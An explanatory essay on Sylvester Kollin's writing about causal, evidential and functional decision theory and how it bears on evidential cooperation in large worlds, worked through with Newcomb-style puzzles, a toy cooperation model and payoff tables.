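# Sylvester Kollin on evidential cooperation in large worlds and AI agents

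## What evidential cooperation in large worlds is, and what Kollin has written about it

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is the idea that an agent can further its own values by helping the values of distant agents whom it will never meet or affect. If you decide to help, that is a sign that agents who think as you do will decide to help as well, and some of them are in a position to help what you value. Caspar Oesterheld introduced the idea in a 2017 paper. CLR's *Overview* of the subject gives its earlier name, "multiverse-wide superrationality". (CLR is the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group where some of the work took place, though ECL is not among its current priorities.)

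Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) depends on an old dispute in decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. The dispute is over whether you should weigh only what your choice causes or also what it indicates. Sylvester Kollin, a philosopher at Stockholm University, has written mostly about this dispute and only a little about ECL itself.

### The Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

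The dispute is usually introduced with a game against a copy of yourself. Chi (the forum name of Linh Chi Nguyen) and Aldred give a simple version in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs* (2024), an Effective Altruism Forum explainer. You and an exact copy of you each have two buttons. The defect button pays you $1, and the cooperate button pays your copy $2. Neither of you sees the other's choice before choosing, you will never interact again, and you care only about your own money.

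You and your copy each get $2 if you both cooperate and $1 if you both defect. If only one of you defects, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing. So whatever your copy does, you get $1 more by defecting. But your copy reasons exactly as you do and will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are that you both cooperate or both defect, and you get more if you both cooperate.

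What should you do? That depends on your decision theory.

- Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. Your button has no effect on your copy's button, so you defect.
- Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that gives the highest expected value conditional on your taking it. Given that you cooperate, your copy almost certainly cooperates too, so you cooperate.
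- Under functional decision theory (FDT), you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision algorithm wherever that algorithm runs. It runs in your copy as well as in you, so you set it to cooperate.

A decision theory can be updateless, meaning that an agent who uses it follows the policy that looks best from its prior beliefs, whatever it has learned since. Suppose you found out your copy's choice before making your own. Under ordinary EDT, you would defect, because your choice would no longer be evidence about your copy's. An updateless agent would still cooperate if the best policy, judged from its prior beliefs, was to cooperate even after learning the copy's choice.

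Exact copies are rare. Chi and Aldred list less and less similar partners: a copy wearing shoes of a different colour, a copy who has spent a year in a different environment, an identical twin, a random human, a random alien, and a random intelligent being of any kind, including AIs. They use "acausal influence" to mean whatever makes such a partner more likely to cooperate when you do. For a follower of EDT, its size is the difference your choice makes to the probability that your partner cooperates.

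In the button game, cooperating costs you $1 for certain and earns you $2 times the increase in your partner's probability of cooperating, so it pays only if the increase exceeds one half. It surely does with the copy in odd shoes. With a random human it very likely does not, and with a random alien the increase is smaller still. If the world contained only one stranger, EDT would therefore give you little reason to cooperate with them. The case for ECL depends on there being a great many strangers.

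### From a twin to a large world

Oesterheld's paper, *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, applies the twin's reasoning to the whole universe. The universe is probably far larger than the part we can see, and perhaps infinite. If so, it probably contains a great many agents, some of whom make decisions in roughly the way you do. They are too far away to exchange signals with you, but no signal passed in the twin case either.

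Cooperation offers gains because many of these agents want different things from you, which leaves room for an ordinary kind of bargain. If they all shared your values, you would do what you were going to do anyway. A civilisation that has put nearly all its resources into one good may get little from adding the last tenth, while spending that tenth on another good could matter a lot to agents with different values. Some civilisations are also better placed than others to produce a given good, and some goods can be produced together with little loss of either. Chi and Aldred borrow an example from Richard Ngo, who imagines one society devoted to individual happiness and another devoted to meaningful relationships. The first could foster relationships with little loss of happiness, and would gladly do so if the second likewise fostered happiness. Oesterheld proposes that cooperating agents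 each maximise a compromise utility function, a single scoring of outcomes that gives weight to everyone's values.

ECL is easily confused with acausal trade, which also involves agents who cannot communicate. In acausal trade, I help you on condition that you help me. Each of us has to predict what the other will do, perhaps by simulating the other's reasoning, and decide whether to help based on that prediction. ECL has no such condition. I help, and my helping is evidence that others like me help too.

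Chi and Aldred illustrate the difference with an example. Agent A can keep $1 or give $4 to B. Agent B can keep $1 or give $5 to C. Agent C can keep $2 or give $7 to A. All three know that they make decisions in very similar ways; they might be copies of one language model with almost identical prompts. B cannot repay A, so the two cannot trade. But A can describe her choice as keeping or giving, and can expect C to describe his in the same way. If she gives, C probably gives too, and she receives $7 instead of keeping $1. A therefore does not need to find the agent who can repay her, as long as she is generous towards agents who make decisions as she does.

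The argument depends heavily on the relabelling. Clapping hands and stamping wheels (the actions in the original example) look like the same decision only once both agents have described them as "giving". Real agents in different parts of the universe will have options that differ far more. Chi and Aldred respond that every such agent faces the more abstract question of whether to commit to acting cooperatively towards others who do ECL, whatever that involves locally. This helps if distant agents do frame their choice that way, but nobody can check whether they do.

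### A toy model

Chi and Aldred offer a numerical model of how much influence over strangers ECL needs. Of 1,000,000 agents, 10,000 share your values, including you, and the other 990,000 have values that are neutral from your point of view. Each agent can either defect, producing $1 worth of what it values, or cooperate, producing $3 worth of value spread evenly over all million agents' values. Your choice raises the probability that another agent chooses the same way by 0.002 if it shares your values and by 0.001 if it doesn't.

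Suppose you defect. You get your own $1, plus $1 from each of 9,999 like-minded agents multiplied by 0.002, which makes $21.00.

Now suppose you cooperate. One per cent of all agents share your values, so one per cent of any cooperator's $3, or three cents, goes to what you care about. Your own contribution is therefore three cents. The like-minded agents add 9,999 × 0.002 × $0.03, or about 60 cents. The agents with other values add 990,000 × 0.001 × $0.03, which is $29.70. The total is $30.33, and cooperating wins. (Chi and Aldred's own sum has 9,999 squared where it should have 9,999 times 10,000, but the slip alters the total by less than a cent.)

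Almost all the benefit comes from strangers who do not share your values. Your cooperation raises the chance that each of them cooperates by only a tenth of a percentage point, but across 990,000 agents that means 990 extra cooperators in expectation. Oesterheld compares this to drawing from a box of a million balls, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue. You can be nearly certain that quite a few are blue without knowing which ones.

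The result is more sensitive to some inputs than to others. In the table below, the top row comes from Chi and Aldred, and the other rows are new calculations using the same formula.

| Influence on agents with your values | Influence on agents with other values | Defect | Cooperate | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.001 | $21.00 | $30.33 | Cooperate |
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | $11.00 | $15.18 | Cooperate |
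| 0.002 | 0.0005 | $21.00 | $15.48 | Defect |
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | $2.00 | $1.54 | Defect |

Halving your influence on agents with other values reverses the choice, unless your influence on like-minded agents is halved too. Chi and Aldred do not give the threshold, but it follows from their figures that if the influence on like-minded agents stays at 0.002, defecting becomes better once the influence on the others drops below about 0.0007.

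A general version of this threshold is easy to derive, again from their set-up and not in their text. Let f be the fraction of agents who share your values and g the value a cooperator produces for each $1 given up. Let p be your influence on like-minded agents and q your influence on the rest. When the population is large enough for your own direct contribution not to matter, cooperating wins if

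q / p > (1 − gf) / (g(1 − f)).

When few agents share your values, the right-hand side is close to 1/g. With f at 0.01 and g at 3, it is about 0.33. So if cooperation triples the value produced, you need about a third as much influence over agents who disagree with you as over agents who agree. If it multiplied the value by ten, you would need about a tenth as much.

Chi and Aldred conclude that only the ratio of the two influences matters, not their absolute level. This holds for very large populations, as they clarify in a footnote, but it can fail in smaller ones. In the bottom row of the table, both influences are cut twentyfold, and the $1 you take directly outweighs everything else. In a population of a million, this reversal happens once both influences are cut a little more than tenfold. In a population of a billion with the same proportions, it would take a cut of about ten-thousandfold.

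The model has other limits. If more than a third of all agents shared your values, cooperating would be better even for its direct effects, since over $1 of your own $3 would go to those values. This is the case in some real situations but not others. The model also fixes your influence on other groups regardless of whether cooperation benefits them. With the original influences, a group of fewer than about a thousand agents does better by defecting, so its members would have no reason to follow your lead. An earlier draft by Nguyen, Aldred and Wasil, in *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, assumes that every value system has the same number of adherents and that all are neutral towards one another. Every agent then faces the same choice as you, which removes the problem. With these numbers, that means a hundred value systems of 10,000 agents each. Our universe is probably not that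 uniform.

### What you have to believe

The model assumes several things that a person would have to believe before acting on ECL. One is that the world is large. Chi and Aldred describe three possibilities, any of which would be enough: space may be infinite; our universe may be one bubble among many, as in the theory of eternal inflation; or quantum mechanics may describe a growing number of parallel branches, as in the Everett interpretation. The evidence is good but not decisive. Chi and Aldred cite a 2011 analysis by Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk that puts the probability that space is exactly flat, and so infinite, at 98.6% or 46.2% depending on the prior, and Aldred regards even those figures as contentious. Chi and Aldred disagree about how likely a very big but finite universe is to hold enough agents. The Everett branches are less useful than they look, because many of the agents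 there would be near-copies of us who already share our values.

You also have to care about what happens in distant places. In the toy model, three cents of the $30.33 come from your own spending and the rest comes from agents you will never observe. Someone who cares only about the reachable universe is comparing $1 with three cents, and should take the dollar. ECL therefore suits a person who wants less suffering wherever it occurs, but is of little use to one who wants to look after their own family.

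The model also assumes a correlation of 0.001 with agents who hold other values. No one has measured this number, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Chi and Aldred suggest that reasoning tends to converge, either because there is a correct way to reason or because successful agents reason in similarly effective ways. They call the size of the ratio "highly contested", and only Chi gives a personal view that it is high enough. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. The threshold above shows that this kind of imbalance would defeat the case for cooperating. The agents with the most power to help you, such as superintelligent AIs with alien goals, may also be the ones whose decisions least resemble yours.

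You need some idea of what the other agents value in order to help them. If you predictably fail to help them, they gain nothing from your attempts to cooperate and have no reason to take part. Nobody can work out the values of a particular alien civilisation by reasoning alone, but broad guesses are more feasible. Agents who think about ECL probably prefer more resources to fewer, and they are more likely to care about happiness and suffering than about the traditional family.

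Finally, cooperation has to produce real gains. In the model, cooperators turn $1 into $3 by assumption. In practice, the multiplier depends on how much agents with different values can benefit one another and how competently they do so. Your net gain also excludes whatever the resources you give up would have achieved for your own values. The other agents must also end up better off by their own values.

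A committed follower of CDT can accept all of this, including that a trillion like-minded strangers make choices that match theirs, and still see no reason to cooperate, because nothing they do will affect any of those strangers. So ECL also needs a decision theory that gives weight to such correlations, and Kollin's work bears on ECL mainly through this requirement.

### Kollin's position and texts

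Kollin is a doctoral student in practical philosophy at Stockholm, writing a dissertation on decision-making under severe uncertainty and unawareness. Being unaware of a possibility means not having thought of it, which is worse than being unsure how likely it is. Kollin has written a few shorter pieces on ECL but does not appear to have published a long treatment of it.

Two are forum posts from September 2022. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kollin (2022) argues that standard FDT fails to produce cooperation between agents who are similar but not identical, and that an evidential updateless theory, which uses conditional probabilities, does better. The post mentions ECL only in a parenthesis, as a reason to be interested in situations like the Prisoner's Dilemma. Kollin concludes that someone who wants their updateless theory to cooperate robustly with similar opponents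 should prefer the evidential version. Kollin does want this, and starts from the assumption that a reasonable decision theory should favour cooperation with a similar opponent, but denies that any decision theory is better than another by an objective measure. The other post, dated 29 September, develops this denial by arguing that FDT is not directly comparable to CDT and EDT.

In 2023, Macé, Clifton and Kollin wrote *Open-minded updatelessness* for CLR. They worry that an early artificial general intelligence might rush to bind itself to an updateless policy before others bind themselves, and later become aware of a possibility that would have changed its mind. They propose that such an agent should revise its prior when its awareness grows, then reassess its plan against that prior. The piece is the closest link between Kollin's work on updatelessness and the subject of the dissertation.

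Kollin's shortest text on ECL, and the one that addresses readers of ECL directly, is part of an FAQ that Chi and Aldred published on 28 February 2024, four days after their explainer. Kollin wrote most of the answer on whether there is any theoretical reason to take noncausal decision theories seriously, but not the rest of the FAQ. Chi and Aldred thank Kollin, among others, for feedback on both pieces, and they write in the explainer that this "does not imply endorsement of all, or any, claims in the post". The acknowledgement is therefore no evidence that Kollin accepts their toy model or their optimism about correlation.

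## Kollin's case against relying on causal decision theory

Kollin's part of the FAQ is for readers who would like to cooperate with a near-copy but distrust noncausal decision theories. Chi and Aldred introduce it as an attempt to show only that nobody should be highly confident in causal decision theory (CDT). Kollin gives three arguments against CDT and defends evidential decision theory against its best-known counterexample. Each point takes only a paragraph or two, and most of the detail is in the works Kollin cites.

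### Why one-boxers end up richer

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. A being who predicts people's choices very accurately sets out two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds $1,000,000 if the being predicted that you would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. You may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

A causalist, who follows CDT, reasons that the predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, and that taking both boxes brings $1,000 more either way. An evidentialist, who follows EDT, treats each choice as evidence about what box B contains. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 on average and two-boxing $11,000. One-boxing has the higher average payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

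Philosophers call Kollin's first argument "Why ain'cha rich?". One-boxers leave with more money on average, and causalists know this before they choose. It seems irrational to choose an option you expect to leave you poorer, so two-boxing seems irrational.

Causalists agree that one-boxers usually end up richer, but deny that this counts against CDT. Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends CDT, holds that two-boxing is rational even though nearly all one-boxers get a million. James Joyce replies that the two-boxer makes the best of the boxes in front of them, while the one-boxer does not and was simply given better boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) call this version of the reply influential in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. A rich eccentric could also pay people for following a foolish decision theory, and that would not make the theory less foolish.

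EDT has a similar problem. Suppose both boxes are transparent. An evidentialist who sees a million in box B will take both boxes, since taking only box B would no longer be evidence about its contents. A good predictor will foresee this and leave box B empty, so people who would take only box B even after seeing the million end up richer. "Why ain'cha rich?" is therefore the weakest of Kollin's arguments, because an evidentialist who uses it against CDT has to explain why it does not also count against ordinary EDT.

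### Selling boxes to a causalist

Kollin next argues that other people can exploit a causalist. In Newcomb's problem, the causalist only gains less than they might have, but in the Adversarial Offer, a case Oesterheld and Conitzer constructed, the causalist hands over money they could have kept.

A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box that she expected the buyer not to take. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer knows all of this.

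Let p1, p2 and p0 be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted they would buy box 1, box 2 or neither. Box 1 contains money if she predicted box 2 or neither, which has probability p0 + p2. Likewise, box 2 contains money with probability p0 + p1. Since p0, p1 and p2 add up to 1, these two probabilities add up to 1 + p0, so at least one of them is a half or more. A half chance of $3 is worth $1.50, and the box costs $1. The causalist cannot affect what is in that box, so they buy it and expect to gain at least 50 cents.

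But the seller has probably foreseen which box they would buy and left it empty. That box holds $3 only a quarter of the time, so it is worth 75 cents on average, 25 cents less than the buyer paid. An evidentialist expects this loss and keeps the dollar, while a causalist expects it only once they have paid.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a certain loss by adding an earlier step. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. At that point the causalist sees Tuesday's purchase as an outsider would, as a deal that loses 25 cents on average, so they pay the 20 cents. They could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Kollin attributes the problem to an inconsistency in how causalists reason. They use causal probabilities for the choice at hand, but forecast their own later choices as they would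 forecast anything else. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, a forum post, outlines a more general trap that requires only a decision in which the causal and evidential expectations differ. The causalist can bet on the outcome as part of the decision, and is offered another bet immediately afterwards, when their expectations have changed.

The seller could make a profit from a causalist even if she were right only 55% of the time, by putting anything between $2 and about $2.22 in the boxes. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds against humans by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

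Schwarz replies in *More troublesome sequential choices* that this is not the best version of CDT. A causalist should act on the beliefs they have when they choose, and those beliefs shift during deliberation. As you lean towards box 1, you come to think it is empty and box 2 is full, so you start to lean towards box 2, and then the reverse happens. Schwarz concludes that you should remain undecided. If the seller cannot foresee how your indecision will end, the box you take is full half the time and you gain 50 cents on average, while the evidentialist gains nothing. If she can foresee it, no choice is stable, though Schwarz thinks not buying still looks better than buying.

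Oesterheld and Conitzer had already considered buyers who randomise. A seller who sees the buyer toss a coin can empty both boxes. If the buyer is a deterministic program, a seller who has read its source code can predict everything it does. For such a buyer, Schwarz can only reply that buying nothing looks better, or that rationality doesn't settle what to do.

Kollin acknowledges that plan-based, resolute and updateless versions of CDT avoid the Monday trap, because they have the agent choose a whole plan and stick to it. Refusing the cancellation and then buying nothing beats paying 20 cents, so no agent of this kind pays. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that this repair does not help with the single offer, where there is only one decision and the causalist still loses 25 cents on average. It would help if the plan dated from before the prediction, because the plan could then influence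 what the seller predicts. But whether a causalist one-boxed in Newcomb's problem might then depend on whether they had faced some trivial decision beforehand, such as whether to eat a peppermint.

Repairs of this kind stop the causalist from losing money but give them no reason to take up ECL. A plan made early enough can influence a predictor who will later study you, but not a civilisation too far away to receive a signal. Another repair has the buyer consider several probability distributions and judge each option by the one least favourable to it. This buyer declines both boxes, but still two-boxes in Newcomb's problem and would still defect against a twin.

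### Betting on the past, and the psychopath button

Kollin's remaining argument is that CDT sometimes gives advice that is hard to accept. The clearer of two examples is Arif Ahmed's Betting on the Past (2014), which involves no predictor. Bob has a slip of paper with a proposition P on it, and you must take one of two bets on P. Bob tells you that P is the claim that the world's past will cause you to choose Bet 2.

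| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Take Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

You cannot change the past, and Bet 1 pays $9 more than Bet 2 whether or not P is true. Ahmed argues that any theory worth calling causal must therefore favour Bet 1. But if you take Bet 1, the past evidently did not cause you to take Bet 2, so P is false and you lose $1. If you take Bet 2, you should be very confident that P is true and that you have won $1. Kollin considers it clearly irrational to take Bet 1.

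Some philosophers have amended CDT to deal with this case, and Joyce has asked whether it is a genuine decision problem. Someone who is sure that the past has already fixed their act may have nothing left to decide. Brian Hedden accepts Ahmed's point against causal theories and instead defends a counterfactual theory that does not recommend Bet 1. A commenter on the FAQ saw no difficulty, arguing that you make P true by taking Bet 2. This reasoning gives the sensible answer, but a causalist cannot use it, because P is about the past and your act comes later.

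This example resembles ECL more than Kollin's others do. In both, nobody is predicting your choice, and your act is only evidence about something you cannot affect. The evidence is almost conclusive in this example, but not in ECL.

In Andy Egan's psychopath button case, from 2007, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would much prefer a world without them, but he would rather live alongside them than die, and he is confident that only a psychopath would press it. Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to him, his own death is worth −100, and not pressing is worth 0. If he initially thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth 8.9. Once he has decided to press, he may put that chance closer to 95%, which makes pressing worth −94.5.

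Under CDT, Paul should arguably press, since pressing does not make him a psychopath, but he regrets it at once. Kollin notes that philosophers disagree about this much more than about Bet 1. On Schwarz's view of the boxes, Paul should treat his own inclination as evidence, and he would never settle on pressing. Timothy Luke Williamson instead defends pressing. The case therefore counts against CDT only on one contested reading.

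### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

EDT has counterexamples too. *Egan and Agents*, a paper that proposes a modified EDT, presents the counterexamples to CDT and EDT as a dilemma. Kollin discusses one of the counterexamples to EDT, the smoking lesion. Susan believes that smoking does not cause cancer, but that some condition tends to cause both. Whether or not she has cancer, she would rather smoke. Most people think that she should, and CDT implies the same. EDT seems to imply that she shouldn't, because smoking would be a sign that she has the condition.

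The usual answer is the tickle defence, which Kollin credits to Ellery Eells and to Ahmed. The condition presumably leads people to smoke by making them want to, and Susan can notice whether she has this desire (the "tickle"). Suppose people who feel the desire have a 30% chance of cancer, and everyone else has a 5% chance. If Susan feels it, her chance is 30% whether or not she smokes. Her choice adds no evidence because the desire already accounts for the correlation, or "screens it off", so under EDT she smokes.

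Kollin takes from Ahmed the more general point that EDT uses the agent's own conditional credences. In Susan's case, these are how likely she thinks cancer is if she smokes, given everything she knows about herself. How often smokers in the population get cancer matters only so far as it affects those credences. ECL therefore depends on how likely you think distant agents are to help if you do, given what you already know about your own motives.

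Introspection might then remove the correlations that ECL needs. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger argues that some processes of rational deliberation break the link between act and state in Newcomb's problem, so EDT and CDT agree in those cases. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, extended the approach to problems where each option looks worse as you lean towards it, and found that it gave no resolute answer under a plausible account of the tickle. The tickle defence therefore does not always settle what to do, but an evidentialist cannot rely on it in Susan's case and ignore it for distant agents.

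A supporter of ECL can point out that Susan's condition works through a desire she can notice before she chooses, whereas a twin's choice matches yours because you both reason in the same way, and you may not know what you will conclude until you have finished reasoning. This argument is convincing for a twin, but less so for a stranger who resembles you only in a broad sympathy for cooperation, which you could have noticed in yourself beforehand.

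A footnote in Kollin's part mentions XOR Blackmail, a case from Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares. You fear that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. Someone who knows whether it does, and who predicts you accurately, writes to ask for $1,000. They say they would send the letter only if either there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't. An evidentialist pays because paying is now evidence that the house is sound, even though it has no effect on the termites. No tickle defence is available, since under the letter's condition the termites are correlated with the payment itself, even once you know your own desires. Oesterheld and Conitzer list this among the cases where EDT recommends committing to one action beforehand and taking another when the time comes. An updateless evidentialist would follow the earlier policy and keep the $1,000.

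### How far to trust the examples

The reader who commented on Betting on the Past also objected more broadly that thought experiments hardly ever generate evidence. The reader considered it too strong to write that CDT "falls short", because the examples show only that, under certain assumptions, CDT recommends something some people dislike. The reader also found the cases badly underspecified, particularly on how the predictor is supposed to know.

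This is a fair objection to the psychopath button, which depends on an intuition about a strange situation. Chi and Aldred themselves say our intuitions may be poorly trained for such cases. The objection has less force against the Adversarial Offer, where the buyer wants only money and predictably loses it. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that although you might never meet Newcomb's predictor, anyone able to predict a causalist would have a reason to make them the offer.

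Philosophers remain divided on Newcomb's problem. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, from 2020, 39% of 1,071 respondents accepted or leaned towards two boxes, 31% accepted or leaned towards one, and 31% gave some other answer. A further 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Among 48 decision theorists, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a forum post that breaks down the figures. Most experts therefore disagree with Kollin on Newcomb's problem, but it is hard to justify being nearly certain of CDT when a fifth of them favour one-boxing.

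### Hedging between the theories

Chi and Aldred, not Kollin, wrote the FAQ's answer on what to do if you are still unsure which decision theory is right. They rely on *The Evidentialist's Wager*, in which MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that an altruist should usually act as an evidentialist would, even if they think CDT is much more likely to be correct.

The example is a version of Newcomb's problem with medicine. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease, and box B holds ten if the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, expected you to take only that box. Under CDT, two-boxing saves one more life. Under EDT, one-boxing saves 8.8 more in expectation (9.9 against 1.1). If you give EDT a 1% chance of being correct and CDT 99%, the weighted advantage is 0.99 lives for two-boxing and 0.088 for one-boxing, so you take both boxes.

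Suppose people elsewhere face the same choice, and each is one percentage point more likely to one-box if you do. Each of them adds 0.088 lives to the stakes under EDT and nothing under CDT. With 1,025 of them, the stakes under EDT reach 99 lives. One per cent of 99 is 0.99, so the two sides balance, and with any more people the balance favours one-boxing.

The wager assumes that you ought to hedge between decision theories. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a $5 book from the year 10,000 that proves which theory is correct. It would seem reckless not to buy it before choosing, yet if you followed either theory alone, you would save the $5 and act at once. They admit that hedging leads to a regress, since you could also be unsure how to hedge. The wager also assumes that, among distant people, more choose as you do than choose the opposite.

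They also suggest that people's intuitions about Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and the psychopath button may already come from hedging. In a study they ran with others, people were more likely to one-box when more was at stake under EDT. If these intuitions do come from hedging, the psychopath button case that Kollin appeals to is weaker evidence about which theory is true.

The wager may remind you of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to oblige you to hand over your wallet. Chi and Aldred think the comparison is apt for someone who is almost certain of CDT and follows ECL only as a gamble, but they deny that anyone should be that certain. A 1% chance is far higher than the mugger's odds. But MacAskill and colleagues show that in an infinite universe, on one leading method of comparing infinite outcomes, any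 credence in EDT above zero is enough. Someone who gave EDT a one-in-a-trillion chance would also have to follow it, which is hard to distinguish from paying the mugger.

Even if the wager succeeds, it leads you to EDT and not necessarily to ECL. In the medical example, each extra dose saves a life that an altruist cares about, whatever else the person who takes the box may value. ECL requires your choice to be evidence about what agents with different values will do. If it is evidence mainly about agents who share your values, as DiGiovanni thinks plausible, the higher stakes strengthen the case for defecting. The puzzles also stipulate the strength of the correlation, through the seller's 75% accuracy and the one percentage point in the wager. Someone who accepted every argument in Kollin's part of the FAQ would still have to estimate how strongly their choice correlates with those of a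 civilisation nobody has observed, and might reasonably put the correlation close to zero.

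## Kollin's argument that functional decision theory fails with similar agents

You can reject CDT without accepting EDT. FDT, like EDT, recommends cooperating with an exact copy, and Chi and Aldred's FAQ lists it among the theories that arguably support ECL. In *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma*, Kollin argues that FDT no longer recommends cooperation when the copy is not exact.

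Kollin compares two updateless theories that treat an agent as an algorithm whose output is a logical fact, like the fact that 6288 + 1048 = 7336. Under UCDT, which includes standard FDT, you consider what would happen if your algorithm's output were different. Under UEDT, you consider how likely each outcome is given your algorithm's output.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, have the agent choose the act *a* that maximises

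E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)].

V is the value of the outcome, P is the agent's beliefs, x is what it has observed, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" operator sets one variable and updates only the variables downstream of it in the graph. Deleting the "do" gives an evidential version, which updates everything that correlates with the agent's output, whether upstream or downstream. Yudkowsky and Soares mention this version in a footnote but do not use it, because an algorithm has only one actual output, any other output is mathematically impossible, and nobody had defined conditional probabilities for impossible statements.

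### From one ideal to two algorithms

Real agents have too little time and computing power to carry out an ideal decision theory, so they estimate expected utilities from random samples and use rules of thumb for plans that are too long to work through. Two agents with the same ideal theory will probably approximate it differently. Kollin pictures a decision theory as an enormous table that lists an action for every situation. If two agents' tables differ in even one entry, the agents are running different algorithms.

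Under UCDT, you set the output of your own algorithm, which also sets your opponent's action if they run the same algorithm. If they run a different one, your choice doesn't affect their action, and you do better by defecting whatever they do. So you defect, just as a follower of CDT defects against a twin.

The two outputs are still related, because both agents are approximating the same ideal. Kollin draws an arrow from the ideal to each approximation, as though each agent took the ideal's recommendation and added random noise. Kollin admits to having no great argument for these arrows and to being unsure what causation between logical statements means. But UEDT requires only a correlation. If your approximation cooperates, that is evidence that the ideal recommends cooperating, and so that the other approximation cooperates too. Under UEDT, you should then cooperate if the evidence is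 strong enough and nothing screens it off.

Levinstein and Soares (2020) had suggested otherwise in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, which describes an FDT agent who cooperates because the other player is running "(a close approximation of) my algorithm". Kollin finds no explanation of why a close approximation would be enough. Levinstein and Soares do state that your output and that of an imperfect approximation of you "should still counterfactually covary". They know what they want from a theory of similarity between algorithms, but they acknowledge that no full theory exists yet.

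Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators of different designs, which give the same answer to the same sum. But two approximations of a decision theory may not compute exactly the same function, as two working calculators do. Yudkowsky and Soares add that errors weaken the dependence without eliminating it, since you can still be fairly sure that if one calculator shows 7336, the other will too. That is true, but it treats the first calculator's answer as evidence about the second's, which is how an agent reasons under UEDT.

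Kollin applies the same argument to Newcomb's problem, with a less definite result. A UCDT agent might take both boxes if the predictor is merely a good psychologist. But if she models the agent's own approximation, her prediction depends on it, and the agent has good reason to take only one box.

### How much similarity each theory needs

Kollin gives no numbers, so the calculations here are a new illustration using the payoffs from Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Cooperating therefore gives the other player $1,000,000 and costs you $1,000.

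Under UEDT, you multiply $1,000,000 by the amount your cooperation raises the probability that the other player cooperates. You cooperate if the result is more than $1,000, which means the increase must exceed 0.001.

Under UCDT, your decision depends on the probability r that you and the other player are running exactly the same algorithm. Cooperating always costs you $1,000, but it secures the other player's $1,000,000 gift only if the algorithms are the same, so you cooperate if r exceeds 0.001.

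Each threshold is the amount a player loses by cooperating divided by the amount the other player gains. In the button game, the other player gains only twice what the cooperator loses, so both thresholds are 0.5.

Kollin considers the possibility that two agents happen to use the same approximation, but thinks it too unlikely to matter, because there are probably infinitely many ways to approximate a theory and the slightest difference breaks the link between the agents. But having infinitely many options does not make each one improbable. People asked to name a whole number, for example, tend to choose a small one. With a million dollars at stake, a UCDT agent needs only a better than one-in-a-thousand chance of a match to cooperate. Two independently written programs might well fall short of that, but two installations of one program could easily exceed it. The claim that FDT defects against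 similar agents therefore needs qualification. Kollin's claim is much harder to dispute in the button game, where the agents have to be more likely than not to be exactly identical.

UEDT is easier to satisfy because the correlation does not have to come from the agents being identical. Suppose each agent independently follows the ideal's recommendation with probability a, and you initially think the ideal is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting. Cooperating rather than defecting then raises the probability that the other agent cooperates by (2a − 1)².

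| Chance that each agent follows the ideal | Increase in the other's probability of cooperating | Million-dollar game | Button game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.0004 | Defect | Defect |
| 60% | 0.04 | Cooperate | Defect |
| 90% | 0.64 | Cooperate | Cooperate |

This model also shows how screening off can undermine UEDT. Suppose both agents are 90% reliable, but you are already 90% sure that the ideal recommends cooperating. Your own choice is then weaker evidence about the ideal, and the increase drops from 0.64 to about 0.39, so you should now defect in the button game. The surer you are that the ideal recommends cooperating, the less reason you have to cooperate, and if you were certain, the increase would be zero. An updateless agent can avoid this by choosing from the standpoint it had before working out what the ideal recommends, but only if its prior was uncertain about that recommendation.

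### Attempts to save cooperation under UCDT

Oesterheld suggested to Kollin that agents might follow the ideal exactly in easy situations, such as a textbook Prisoner's Dilemma, and approximate it only in hard ones. They would then share an algorithm in the easy situations. Kollin replies that important decisions are rarely easy, and that the agents would have to draw the line between easy and hard in exactly the same place, which is unlikely if one has more computing power than the other.

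Requiring an identical line seems excessive. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula sets the output for only one input, not the whole table, so it is unclear why the players' behaviour in other situations should matter. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz similarly asks whether you can suppose that FDT gives a different answer to one problem while holding its answers to other problems fixed, and he finds no account of how such suppositions work. But treating each input separately does not solve FDT's problem, because the input includes the agent's beliefs, and two agents in different places will hardly ever have identical beliefs.

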